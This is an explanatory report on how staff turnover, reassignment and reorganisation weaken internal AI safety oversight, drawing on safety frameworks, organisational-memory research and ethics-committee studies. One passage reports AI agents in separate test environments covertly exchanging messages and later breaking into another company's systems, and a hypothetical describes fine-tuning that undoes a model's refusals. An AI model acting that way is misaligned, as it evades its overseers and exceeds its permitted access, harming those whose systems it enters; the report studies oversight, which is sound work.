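# Staff Turnover and the Erosion of AI Oversight

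## What AI oversight depends on besides written rules

Companies that build the most capable AI systems check them before and after release. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Company staff then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside specialists sometimes test the model too, and a board committee may review the result. An oversight arrangement is any standing process or body whose job is to check the developer's decisions.

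Much of this work requires judgement. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). A company can write down who decides and which tests come first, but it is harder to write down what the standard is in an awkward case, or why it was set where it was last time. Often only the people who did the work know, and those people change. Turnover is any change in who does a job, whether someone resigns, moves to another team or reaches the end of a fixed term.

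In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model and wants to sell fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further on their own data. A safety reviewer recommends release on the condition that only customers the company has vetted may fine-tune it. Her reason is a test in which colleagues fine-tuned the model on a few hundred harmless-looking examples, after which it answered questions about pathogens that it used to refuse. The file records the condition but not the test. A year later she leaves. Her successor finds the condition in the file, along with a request from the product team to drop it because the newest model refuses dangerous questions far more reliably. Fine-tuning may still weaken those refusals, but a successor who doesn't know about the test could find the argument convincing.

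### Who checks an AI developer

AI oversight usually starts with a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which tests and safeguards are required at different levels of dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is one example. A safety review is the internal process of applying such a policy to a particular model.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets out the steps of a review. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report covers how severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each route to harm, the evidence that it works and the remaining risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI staff. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose others. It makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous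 case falls under the framework, but it cannot stop a release. The chief executive or a delegate decides on releases, can do so without the group, and appoints its members and chair.

Anthropic gives more weight to a single staff post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this officer approves development and release decisions, reviews major contracts, receives reports of breaches and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". In-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the officer then decide together. The policy's governance section gives no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can choose some of Anthropic's directors, normally receive the report after the decision.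 The main exception, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and a separate council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complements its reviews. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in the newsletter Frontier Risk, called the framework's new governance section thin and noted how far it still relies on internal judgement.

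A red team supplies some of the evidence for a review. Its members, who may be employees or hired outsiders, get access to a model and try to find its faults by attacking or misusing it as an adversary would. They report the faults they find, with the prompts or methods that exposed them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists expert red-teaming among the evidence for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The team has no power over the release, so the effect of its findings depends on how the reviewers use them.

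Advisory bodies consist mostly of outsiders and usually cannot bind the company. Asking for advice can also be optional, as in OpenAI's 2026 framework, which provides that the company "may solicit" the views of outside experts. A newer arrangement is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with access inside the company close to that of an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors. They have influence mainly through what they publish. Apollo considers it essential that OpenAI agreed to let it publicly explain the limits on its work.

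The board sits above all of these. According to OpenAI (2025), its Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, oversees major releases and can delay one until the company resolves the committee's concerns. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had slowed a model down on many other occasions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes that testimony but worries that the members are part-time and says it found no public sign of dedicated staff to support them. Such a committee probably depends heavily on what the company's own employees bring to it.

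In the hypothetical case, the red team found the fault, the reviewer turned it into a condition, and the chief executive accepted her advice. The board committee would have learned of this only if someone had thought to mention it.

### How people leave, and what "nobody lost their job" leaves out

A reviewer might leave her role in several ways. If she resigns, she chooses when to leave and may have weeks to brief a successor. If she is dismissed, she may lose access to her files the same day. If she is reassigned, she stays at the company but does other work. A reorganisation changes teams or reporting lines, and can break up a group even if all its members stay. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024 and moved some of its members to other groups (Carrier Management, 2024). Two years later, the company was reported to have broken up its Preparedness team, though OpenAI disputes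 this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

A reassignment or reorganisation can leave a company making oversight decisions without a reviewer's knowledge, often without anyone losing their job. Suppose the reviewer now works on another product. She remembers the pathogen test, but requests to change release conditions no longer reach her, so she never sees the one that matters. Her successor does not know there is anything to ask her about, and her new manager has no reason to give her time for old safety files, so the decision goes ahead without her.

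Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and the chair is supposed to rotate. The framework allows reappointment for "continuity of knowledge and experience" but also calls for "fresh and timely perspectives". Embedded assessors have even shorter terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. When assessors leave, they take with them some of what they learned about how the company's internal systems behave. Fixed terms can also let leadership remove someone quietly by not reappointing them.

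### Where a company keeps its memory

Institutional memory is what an organisation can still recall and use from its past decisions. The standard account comes from a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?* counts more than 300 later articles that cite it. Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories* summarises their argument: each decision leaves behind information about the problem that prompted it and about the response. This information is spread across five stores, and it affects later decisions only when somebody retrieves it.

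- **Individuals** hold their own recollections. The reviewer remembers the test.
- **Culture** is the shared language and habits of thought in a group. Her old team may have treated every fine-tuning request with suspicion.
- **Transformations** are the procedures that turn inputs into results, such as a release checklist with a line about vetting.
- **Structures** are the roles and reporting lines. Someone's job description includes signing off changes to release conditions.
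- **Ecology** is the physical workplace. If the reviewer sits beside the red team, she hears about odd results over lunch.

The invented file recorded the decision but not the problem that prompted it. A reorganisation can damage several stores of organisational memory at once, since it changes the structure, moves the desks and splits up the group that shared the habits. Walsh and Ungson's list of these stores has no separate place for a company's own files and databases. That gap is awkward for AI developers, because their reviews produce a lot of paperwork.

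The reviewer could have explained the reason for the condition in writing, in a single paragraph, but nobody asked her to. OpenAI's 2026 framework requires a written justification for accepting a risk to include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification may stop holding. Under a rule like that, the invented file might have warned that any relaxation depends on showing that fine-tuning no longer undoes the refusals. In a real example, the change log of Anthropic (2026) records that in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between its model evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Anyone who later proposes a different interval can see why the company chose six months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning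 run continues, though the company describes full safety cases, the rigorous written arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

Tacit knowledge is a harder problem. It is know-how that people use but have not written down, and may be unable to write down fully. The reviewer had a feel for which harmless-looking requests deserved a test, and a longer form would not have captured it. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 showed the value of such judgement. According to Not For Private Gain, a team there noticed in May that AI agents in separate test environments were swapping messages on an improvised board, but nobody on the team recognised the importance of this. In July, agents from those environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

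### Authority that belongs to the post, and authority that belongs to the person

A successor needs authority as well as knowledge. Formal authority is power that a rule, charter or law gives to a post or body, whoever fills it. The OpenAI committee's right to delay a release is formal, so it passes to the next set of directors. Informal authority rests on a person's reputation, relationships and access. Google DeepMind (2025) says its AGI Safety Council, an internal group that recommends safety measures, is led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company. His standing presumably gives the council's recommendations more weight, and a new leader with the same terms of reference might not get the same hearing.

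Kolter's testimony suggests how formal authority and respect for the people who hold it work together. He said that requests for data held up models more often than formal demands for delay did. Anyone can ask for data, but people answer a committee promptly when it could block the release, and perhaps also when they respect whoever is asking. His testimony does not separate these effects.

Written rules have limits too, because companies can rewrite their own policies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, observed that since Anthropic can change its policy at any time, "the central principle is trust". That may understate the procedure, since the board must approve each change in consultation with the Trust. Still, his point holds for any rule a company makes for itself, because the rule lasts only as long as the people with a say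 over it want to keep it.

### What the departure might change

The reviewer's departure could damage oversight in three ways. The company may lose knowledge, so that her successor drops the condition because nobody can say what it was for. The role may also lose authority. Perhaps the old reviewer once held up a launch and was proved right, and product managers took her calls after that. Her successor knows about the test and objects, but hears of the launch only after the company has announced the date. Or the company may lose the oversight body, if it never fills the post and hands the reviewer's duties to the product team. The condition then stays in the file with nobody to enforce it. A good handover note would fix the first problem but do very little for the other two.

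The successor may also judge the condition better than the old reviewer, who fought for it and may have stopped questioning it. A newcomer who asks what it is for and gets no answer may rerun the test. The weakness may have gone because the company now screens all fine-tuning data. Or the condition may never have protected anyone because vetted customers have been reselling their access. New people can also bring expertise. Paul Christiano, a longtime researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Adding a member with those views does not obviously weaken the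 committee.

Turnover may weaken oversight, or people may leave because somebody has already weakened it. In both cases, an outsider may see only that a reviewer left and that the company dropped the condition a few months later. If she left to look after a sick parent, her absence may well explain the change. But if she resigned because the chief executive had overruled her on the last three releases and halved her testing time, the company would probably have dropped the condition even if she had stayed, and her resignation was a symptom of weakened oversight. Both can happen at once if a weakened review drives out the last person who would have objected to weakening it further.

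Telling these apart requires knowing what was happening before the departure, and companies seldom publish that. Another approach is to look at people who left for reasons unrelated to the quality of oversight. Expired terms look promising because their end dates are set in advance, but where leadership decides on reappointment, as at OpenAI, even the end of a term may reflect how welcome the reviewer's objections were.

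## How knowledge decays when staff leave

In the hypothetical case, the company gradually lost the knowledge of why the vetting condition existed. When the red team ran the fine-tuning test, perhaps six people understood the result and why it mattered. Only the condition went into the file, because the release required nothing more. Some of the six moved to other work and stopped thinking about the result, and then the reviewer left. The loss did no harm until the product team asked to drop the condition, and for most of that time nobody at the company would have noticed the loss.

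Organisations can also keep a lesson long after everyone who learned it has gone. Levitt and March (1988), in a review of research on organisational learning, describe organisations as turning lessons from their history into routines that guide later behaviour. The vetting condition is a routine of this kind, and it works as long as people follow it. But it gives a successor little help when somebody proposes an exception, and safety reviewers probably spend much of their time on exceptions.

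### How fast a shipyard forgot

Researchers have measured forgetting mostly in factories, where output is easy to count. During the Second World War, American yards built thousands of Liberty ships, cargo vessels of one standard design, and needed fewer hours of labour per ship as they gained experience. The usual way to model such a learning curve treats every ship a yard has ever built as experience of equal worth. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), allowed older experience to count for less:

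K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the yard's stock of knowledge at the end of month t, in units of output, and K(t−1) is the stock a month earlier. The yard's output during the month, q(t), stands for the new experience gained. The share of the old stock that survives from one month to the next is λ (lambda). If λ is 1, no knowledge is lost and the equation gives the ordinary learning curve. If λ is 0, the stock is only the knowledge gained that month.

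Nobody can observe K directly, so the three researchers modelled each yard's monthly output as depending on its labour, its building berths and the knowledge it had at the start of the month. The λ that best fitted the records was about 0.75 a month. The half-life of knowledge is the number of months n for which λⁿ equals one half, or ln(0.5)/ln(λ), which is 2.4 months when λ is 0.75. A yard that stopped building would have about 3% of its knowledge left after a year. A yard that launched one ship every month would never hold more than four ships' worth of knowledge, because at that level the quarter it loses each month equals what it adds. The economist Peter Thompson later re-examined the Liberty ships and found slower forgetting, so the figure of 0.75 is less certain than the finding that some knowledge faded.

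Argote, Beckman and Epple tested whether worker turnover explained the loss of knowledge at shipyards and found no significant relationship. One plausible reason is that the yards had split the work into simple, repeated jobs that a new welder could learn quickly. Much of a yard's knowledge may also have been built into its layout, its tools and the order in which it assembled a hull, which stayed the same when a welder left. Safety reviews have few of these protections, because a handful of people do the work and no two cases are quite alike. The shipyard result is therefore weak evidence that departures would do as little harm to safety reviews.

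The rate of 0.75 does not carry over to safety review either, since nobody has a monthly count of good safety judgements from which to estimate λ. The form of the equation probably does carry over, and q(t) is the term to worry about. Shipyards practised constantly, but an AI company may face a hard question about fine-tuning access only once a year, so its reviewers have few chances to refresh their knowledge. Even if that knowledge decayed much more slowly, with λ at 0.9 a month, only 28% of what they learned from one such case would remain when the next arrived.

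### The chance that somebody still remembers

Some knowledge, such as why the vetting condition exists, is lost all at once when the last person who has it leaves. Suppose each person who knows the reason has the same chance d of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that a particular person is still there after t years is (1 − d)ᵗ. After three years, that chance is 51% with annual turnover of 20%, and 27% with turnover of 35%. These turnover rates are illustrative.

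If n people knew the reason, the chance that at least one of them remains is 1 − (1 − (1 − d)ᵗ)ⁿ. With two people, this is 76% at the lower rate of turnover and 47% at the higher one. With six, it is 99% at the lower rate and 85% at the higher one. On these figures, a reviewer who explains her reasoning to a few more colleagues greatly reduces the risk that it will be lost.

The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that people leave independently. People who know the reason for a safety decision tend to work in the same team, under the same manager, and rival companies may want to hire several of them at once. A reorganisation can also split them up in a day, as may have happened when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the whole team goes at some point in the three years. Otherwise, people leave independently, at a rate that keeps each person's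 overall chance of remaining at 51%. Average turnover is then the same as before, but having more colleagues who know the reason gives much less protection against losing it.

| People who knew the reason | 20% a year, independent | 35% a year, independent | Same average as 20%, but the whole team may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 27% | 51% |
| 2 | 76% | 47% | 65% |
| 6 | 99% | 85% | 70% |

The figures in the last column cannot exceed 70%, however many people in the team know the reason. If one more person, in an unrelated department, also knew it and had the same 51% chance of staying, the figure for six people would rise from 70% to 85%.

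Departures seem to cluster. Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2016), in *Collective turnover*, pooled studies that recorded turnover alongside other personnel changes, such as transfers and dismissals, and found a correlation of 0.35 between the two, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They suspect contagion: people who watch a colleague find a better job realise that they could do the same, and those who stay inherit the extra work. A bad manager who drives out one person after another would produce the same correlation, but the effect on institutional memory is the same. The correlation was 0.39 in banking and technology, but there was no significant relationship in hospitals. The 30% in the example is invented and can't be derived from these correlations, which compare rates across workplaces.

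Even the last column of the table overcounts in one respect, because it includes anyone still on the payroll, such as a reviewer whom the company has moved to another product.

### Knowing whom to ask

The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory for the way people use one another as memory aids. A group's transactive memory combines what each member knows with a shared sense of who knows what. In 1991 Wegner, Erber and Raymond compared it to a set of linked computers, each holding a short directory of what is stored on the others. No machine needs a copy of everything as long as its directory is up to date.

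*Exploring the Effects of Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems* (Xu, 2003) describes three processes that keep a transactive memory system going: members learn who the experts are, pass new information to the right expert, and go back to that expert when they need the information. Some work hardly requires this. In Xu's example, everyone on a team that sells cosmetics can learn the whole range, but a team that sells ice cream production lines needs salespeople, designers and engineers who know different things and can find one another. AI safety review is more like selling production lines. One specialist can tell whether an answer about pathogens is dangerous, another understands how attackers break into networks, and a third may remember how the company tested its last model.

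Specialisation lets a group know far more than any member could, since nobody has to learn what a colleague already knows. For the same reason, as Xu points out, the group is extremely vulnerable when an expert leaves. Even a replacement with equal expertise may need time to find out who knows what.

A departure can also put other people's knowledge out of reach. Suppose the reviewer never saw the details of the fine-tuning test and knew only that a colleague on the red team had run it. After she leaves, the colleague still has and remembers the results, but nobody tells him that the product team wants to drop the condition, because she was the only person who connected him with it. When he next sees an odd result, he may not think of sending it to her successor, whom he has never met. Xu counts changes in reporting lines and duties as a form of turnover for this reason, and expects the worst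 damage when a group loses somebody who controls or channels the flow of information. The argument is theoretical, and Xu did not test it on real organisations.

*The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) reports an experiment in which 109 four-person groups worked on two problem-solving tasks. In some groups all members could talk to each other, while in others all communication went through one central member. The researchers replaced a member in some groups of each kind. Among the groups that talked freely, those with stable membership developed stronger transactive memory and performed better than those with a newcomer. The centralised groups showed the opposite pattern. After a newcomer joined, pairs of members communicated more often and the groups performed better.

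The researchers' explanation is that people who talk freely arrange the work around one another's abilities, and a newcomer cannot see the arrangement. The others tend to ignore what she offers and expect her to fill the old member's place. In a centralised group, she can see at once that everything goes to the person in the middle. Argote and colleagues also cite a 2007 experiment by Kyle Lewis and colleagues, in which groups with one replaced member did worse than both stable groups and groups whose entire membership had changed. If groups forgot only because departing members took knowledge with them, the entirely new groups should have done worst. The result makes more sense if the remaining members kept relying on an outdated idea of who knew what.

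In the hypothetical case, where only the reviewer is replaced, her old colleagues may keep assuming that her successor checks certain things, when the successor doesn't know she is supposed to. The experiment is a poor guide to how much damage that does. Its participants came from a university pool, with an average age of 22, and had little shared history to lose. The tasks also rewarded new ideas, which gave newcomers an advantage they may not have when the job is to remember why an old safeguard exists.

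Kathleen Carley had found a similar contrast by computer simulation in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (1992). Her model organisation faces a series of similar but not identical problems, each too complex for one person to grasp. Its members base decisions on their own past experience, and some of them leave from time to time. Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover hurt hierarchies less, particularly when the task could not be broken into separate parts. Carley attributed the effects of turnover to where the organisation's memory was held, which in her model was in individuals and the advisory relationships between them.

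A release decision is partly indivisible, because how strong the safeguards must be depends on how dangerous the model is. OpenAI's release process, with the chief executive at the top, looks more like a hierarchy, while a red team whose members swap ideas all day looks more like a team. If the simulation carries over to real organizations, the red team would learn more than the hierarchy would while its membership held steady, and would suffer more from rapid turnover. This comparison deserves little weight, since real structures are mixed. The simulation also concerns learning, so it doesn't show whether a chief executive would take a new adviser as seriously as the old one.

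### Turnover and performance across many organisations

If departures destroy valuable knowledge, organisations with high turnover should perform worse. On average they do, but only slightly. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples and found a correlation of −0.03 between turnover and performance. The negative sign means that performance falls as turnover rises. The correlation was −0.08 for managers, and −0.12 when performance was measured by quality and safety. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw, 2013) reported a stronger overall correlation of −0.15. The correlation was about the same for voluntary departures, −0.17 for cuts in the workforce, and almost zero (−0.01) for dismissals.

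The two analyses differ partly because they draw on different studies. In 2016, Hancock and colleagues compared them with a third analysis published the same year as those two. Only 29 studies appeared in all three, and more than 90 papers appeared in just one. Their larger analysis found an overall correlation of −0.04, with stronger correlations for service quality (−0.22) and innovation (−0.23).

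These correlations are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, and for −0.12 that is about 1.4%. Turnover may not cause even that much, since bad management could both drive staff away and hurt performance. Poor results could also make people leave, although Hancock and colleagues found no significant link between past performance and later turnover.

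An average near zero could mean that departures hardly matter, or that harmful and helpful departures cancel each other out. Park and Shaw's figure for dismissals favours the second explanation, because a firm that dismisses its weakest performers may gain about as much as it loses. An AI company would not get that offsetting gain if it dismissed a reviewer for being too good at finding problems.

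The quality and safety figure is the most relevant of these to AI oversight, but it is still not a close match. Researchers can correlate turnover only with performance that is recorded, such as accidents, defects and complaints. If a reviewer wrongly drops a safeguard, nothing may happen for years, and the company's figures may even improve because the product reaches customers sooner. The averages also cover whole workforces, while the worry about safety review concerns a few people with unusual knowledge. They are good evidence that not every rise in turnover harms every organisation, but they don't show how much a company loses when the only person who remembers a particular test resigns.

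### Forgetting while everybody stays

Drug factories are a useful comparison because their staff must follow detailed written procedures and government inspectors check whether they do. In *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (2012), Gopesh Anand, John Gray and Enno Siemsen used US Food and Drug Administration inspection records to track how far inspectors found plants departing over time from good manufacturing practice, the industry's required routines. The time since the last inspection was one of the main predictors of these departures.

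According to an account from the Carlson School, the University of Minnesota business school where Siemsen worked, an inspection renewed attention to the routines, but compliance then tended to decay. The University of Illinois News Bureau reported that the researchers found this drift to be pervasive, even in a strictly regulated industry where consistent products are critical. A later correction to the paper shows that the statistical model used the logarithm of the time since the last inspection, so going from one year to two counts as much as going from two years to four. The FDA has some choice over when it inspects, which complicates the comparison. If inspectors return sooner to plants they distrust, short gaps between inspections will be associated with bad results, and the true decay will be steeper than it appears in the records.

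This decay can happen even when nobody leaves. The researchers attribute it to people gradually ceasing to follow some of the steps, which can happen in a plant where the same staff have worked for years. This is a form of drift, a gradual change in how people apply a standard that nobody decided to make. Acquisitions, which often bring new managers and some departures, halted the decay. The trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing described the helpful case as a takeover by a company with stricter quality codes. So upheaval can restore a routine, and newcomers sometimes restore oversight too.

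The drug plants are a reasonable guide to the parts of a safety review that consist of fixed steps, such as running a set list of tests before release. They are a weaker guide to judgement, where drift may go further because it is harder to see. An FDA inspector can compare a plant's practice with a written procedure, but the vetting condition in the hypothetical file requires only that the company has vetted a customer. In the first year, that might mean an interview and a check on the customer's own security. Two years later, under the same wording, the same reviewer with forty applications waiting might accept just a completed form.

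## Research ethics committees: changing members, changing decisions

Committees that review research on people work with standards about as open to interpretation as the vetting condition. A research ethics committee must approve a study before a hospital tests a new drug or a sociologist interviews prisoners. In the United States, these committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs), and federal rules require them to check that a study's risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Murphy points out in *Ethics Outside the Box* that the rules do not define risk or benefit or explain how to balance them, so members have to use their own judgment.

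Research ethics committees change members over time, and researchers have studied them for decades. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) found 198 empirical studies of research ethics review, the earliest from 1979. AI safety reviews are newer and mostly confidential, and there is no comparable body of research on them.

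### How a board decides

A researcher submits a study plan, or protocol, along with a draft of the consent form. Office staff check the papers and pass them to the board. According to *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017), guidance from the federal Office for Human Research Protections and the FDA, more than half of the members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. Approval needs a majority of those present. The board can approve the study, require changes or refuse it. It can also suspend or end its approval later if the researchers break its requirements or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Amendments, safety reports and periodic reviews may bring the same study back to the board several times.

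An AI safety review has much the same shape, down to the conditions that reviewers may recommend.

Ethics committees rely heavily on discussion to reach their decisions. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, Sidaway, Collett and Kolstoe (2023) asked 151 members how they arrive at an opinion. The answers mentioned discussion more than twice as often as the official form, which lists ten areas to consider. For *Behind Closed Doors* (2011), the sociologist Laura Stark observed and recorded the meetings of three American IRBs and interviewed the chairs of many others. She told Inside Higher Ed that members tended to arrive with disagreements but leave with a consensus, and that the strongest dissent she saw in a vote was an abstention. Much depended on whom the other members accepted as the expert on the point at issue. A change of members could therefore change which arguments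 persuade the committee, even if the rules stay the same.

### Local precedents

Stark found that IRB members decided on a study by comparing it with studies they had handled before, and rarely by applying the broad federal rules. She calls these earlier cases local precedents, because each board has its own. She gave 18 boards the same hypothetical proposal for a study of whether companies screen former convicts by race, and their responses were very different.

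Stark sees nothing inherently wrong with reasoning from past cases, but a board can apply a precedent to a study it does not fit, most likely when the method or area of research is new. Turnover causes a different problem, because members have to remember the precedents they want to use. In *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, a National Academies workshop summary, Stark says that boards with low turnover are likely to develop inertia and look for a narrower set of problems, while those with high turnover are likely to make inconsistent decisions about similar studies over time. The summary gives no figures for either effect, so both are best read as predictions from what she saw in meetings.

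Suppose a board of twelve lets members of a patients' group help with a study's interviews after a short training course, because the standard online course is long and full of technical language. Board members serve three-year terms, and four leave each year. Eight of the people who made the decision are still on the board after one year, four after two years, and none after three. If no similar study has arrived in that time, a researcher who proposes the same arrangement will face a board that has never heard of it.

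If similar studies arrive every few months, the practice of allowing short courses can survive turnover, because each group of newcomers sees the other members accept it. But the newcomers may not learn that the original members allowed a short course for interviews and would have refused it for somebody taking blood samples. A later board could extend the precedent to riskier work without noticing the change. If the same twelve people stay for ten years, they will remember the arrangement but may never ask whether the course works.

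Administrators can preserve precedents when board members change. Before Stark applied to the boards at Princeton and the National Institutes of Health, she talked to their administrators, who explained what concerns each board would have based on the studies it had seen. An administrator with fifteen years in the job may remember cases that no current member does, so her retirement could matter more than the end of any member's term.

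### What people mean by drift

People who complain that institutional review boards have drifted may mean that different boards reach different decisions, that a single board's decisions have changed over the years, or that boards now do things outside their proper job. Turnover is most directly relevant to changes within a single board, but most of the measurements compare different boards.

England's Health Research Authority coordinates 67 research ethics committees and sometimes sends the same real application to several of them. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed the minutes from two of these exercises. They added a third, in which a research team had submitted its own trial to twelve committees without telling them that it was studying their responses. They sorted the comments in the minutes into themes, such as data protection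 or the use of vouchers as payment. They defined a top theme as one that more than half the committees raised, though in practice they also counted themes raised by exactly half. A committee's consistency score is the share of its themes that were top themes, so a committee that raised only top themes would score 1.

| Study under review | Committees | Mean score | Lowest and highest | Opinions |
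|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections | 15 | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.44 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable |
| Sleep boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 0.35 | 0.22 to 0.44 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable |
| Transfusion practices for premature babies | 12 | 0.32 | 0.15 to 0.60 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable |

A provisional opinion asks the researchers for changes or answers before the committee decides. Other committees shared most of the concerns in only one of the 47 reviews. In the transfusion trial, hospitals would have enrolled babies unless their parents opted out. Three committees considered opt-out consent ethically invalid and rejected the trial, while nine eventually approved it, so the result depended on which committee reviewed the application.

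The score measures agreement, not quality. In the herbal medicine exercise, the highest-scoring committee raised nine themes, four of which were top themes. The two lowest-scoring committees each raised 35, including five top themes. They covered more of the common concerns but scored worse because each also raised 30 others. Some of those 30 were probably trivial, but one could have been a real hazard that everybody else missed. At a 2024 webinar, summarised in OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), an FDA official said there were no validated measures of how well boards protect participants.

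The exercises had other weaknesses. In the two official ones, the committees knew they were taking part in a comparison and could not question the researchers. Trace and Kolstoe also had to rely on minutes of uneven quality.

These committees work for one national service and use the same templates, yet they raised very different points. This suggests, as a rough guess, that replacing all of a committee's members at once might change its concerns about as much as concerns differ between committees. That may overestimate the change, since the committee might keep its manager, its files and its reputation among local researchers.

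The evidence that boards have expanded their remit is weaker. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 boards at ten medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. They also often asked for changes to the research design, which many people consider outside an IRB's job. Reducing risk is clearly part of that job, yet the boards did not discuss ways to do so in 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk.

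Observations from a single period can't show that boards used to leave research design alone. Design may also be a proper concern for boards, because a badly designed study exposes people to risk and produces little knowledge. The English committee members who spoke to Sidaway and colleagues were unsure how much of the science they should examine. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, complains instead that many IRBs have moved away from ethical judgement and towards procedure. It cites cases in which boards delayed important research by more than a year. Those cases show that some boards are slow now, but they don't show what the boards were like before.

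Researchers know least about how a single board changes over time. Nicholls and colleagues, whose search ended in March 2014, found 198 studies, of which only two followed data over time and none was a controlled trial. One of the two traced what became of the projects that a British committee approved between 1970 and 1978. The other counted applications, approvals and the changes that a committee required. Nicholls and colleagues do not mention either study linking its data to changes in membership, and they conclude that the lack of research over time made it impossible to analyze change.

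Practitioners report that decisions vary with which members review a study. In *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* (2022), Andrew Hedrick, a senior protocol analyst at Ohio State University, describes a consent document that looks fine to some reviewers until another member asks for more detail a week later. A week is too short for much turnover, so some of the inconsistency that people blame on departures would probably occur anyway.

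### Ten years of approvals

People who deal with IRBs from the outside give more direct testimony about turnover. For *Institutional community engagement leader perspectives on supporting ethical community-engaged research*, Cargill, Shore and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 leaders of American medical centre programmes that help researchers work with local communities. In this kind of research, a church volunteer or a member of a patients' group may join the study team, which may seem strange to a board used to drug trials.

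One interviewee said that there had been a lot of turnover at the local IRB and that reviewers had begun to say nobody from outside the university could join a study team, although the interviewee had a "decade of history" to show otherwise. Another said that support for community research depended on the commitment of the IRB's leaders, and that a change of leadership would mean "going back to the beginning" because nobody had yet built the practice into the institution. Interviewees often described boards that treated each community study as a new problem, even when those boards had settled the same questions before.

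These accounts fit Stark's prediction about boards with high turnover, but they are weak evidence. Cargill and colleagues invited programme leaders at 62 institutions and carried out 17 interviews. Each account comes from a single person. All the interviewees spoke from the applicants' side, and the study covered barriers to community research in general, so nobody compared a board's decisions before and after its members changed. A reviewer at the same IRB might have said that the old approvals were careless, or that the pandemic had made it riskier to send volunteers into people's homes.

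In the dispute over study teams, the applicant remembered the old approvals. Applicants have good reason to remember decisions that went their way, and much less reason to remind a board of a restriction it has forgotten. Hedrick says that investigators usually alert IRB staff to inconsistent decisions, and that they complain, sometimes heatedly, when a board asks for major changes that it did not request in a similar study. If a board forgets to ask for a safeguard it used to require, it will probably hear no complaint. Even if members forget permissions and objections equally often, the board could become more lenient over the years, because applicants correct only the mistakes that make it stricter. This is a conjecture, but it would apply to AI companies too. In the hypothetical case, the product team will remember every fine-tuning request that the reviewers approved, and has no reason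 to bring up the pathogen test.

### What the minutes leave out

Written records ought to help a board whose members have changed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB records* (2020) requires minutes to show who attended, what the board did and how many members voted each way. The minutes must also give the board's reasons for requiring changes to a study or rejecting it, and summarise the discussion of disputed issues. Some decisions, such as waiving the usual consent, need separate written findings. But when a board approves an ordinary study unchanged and nobody objects, the minutes rule does not require it to record its reasons.

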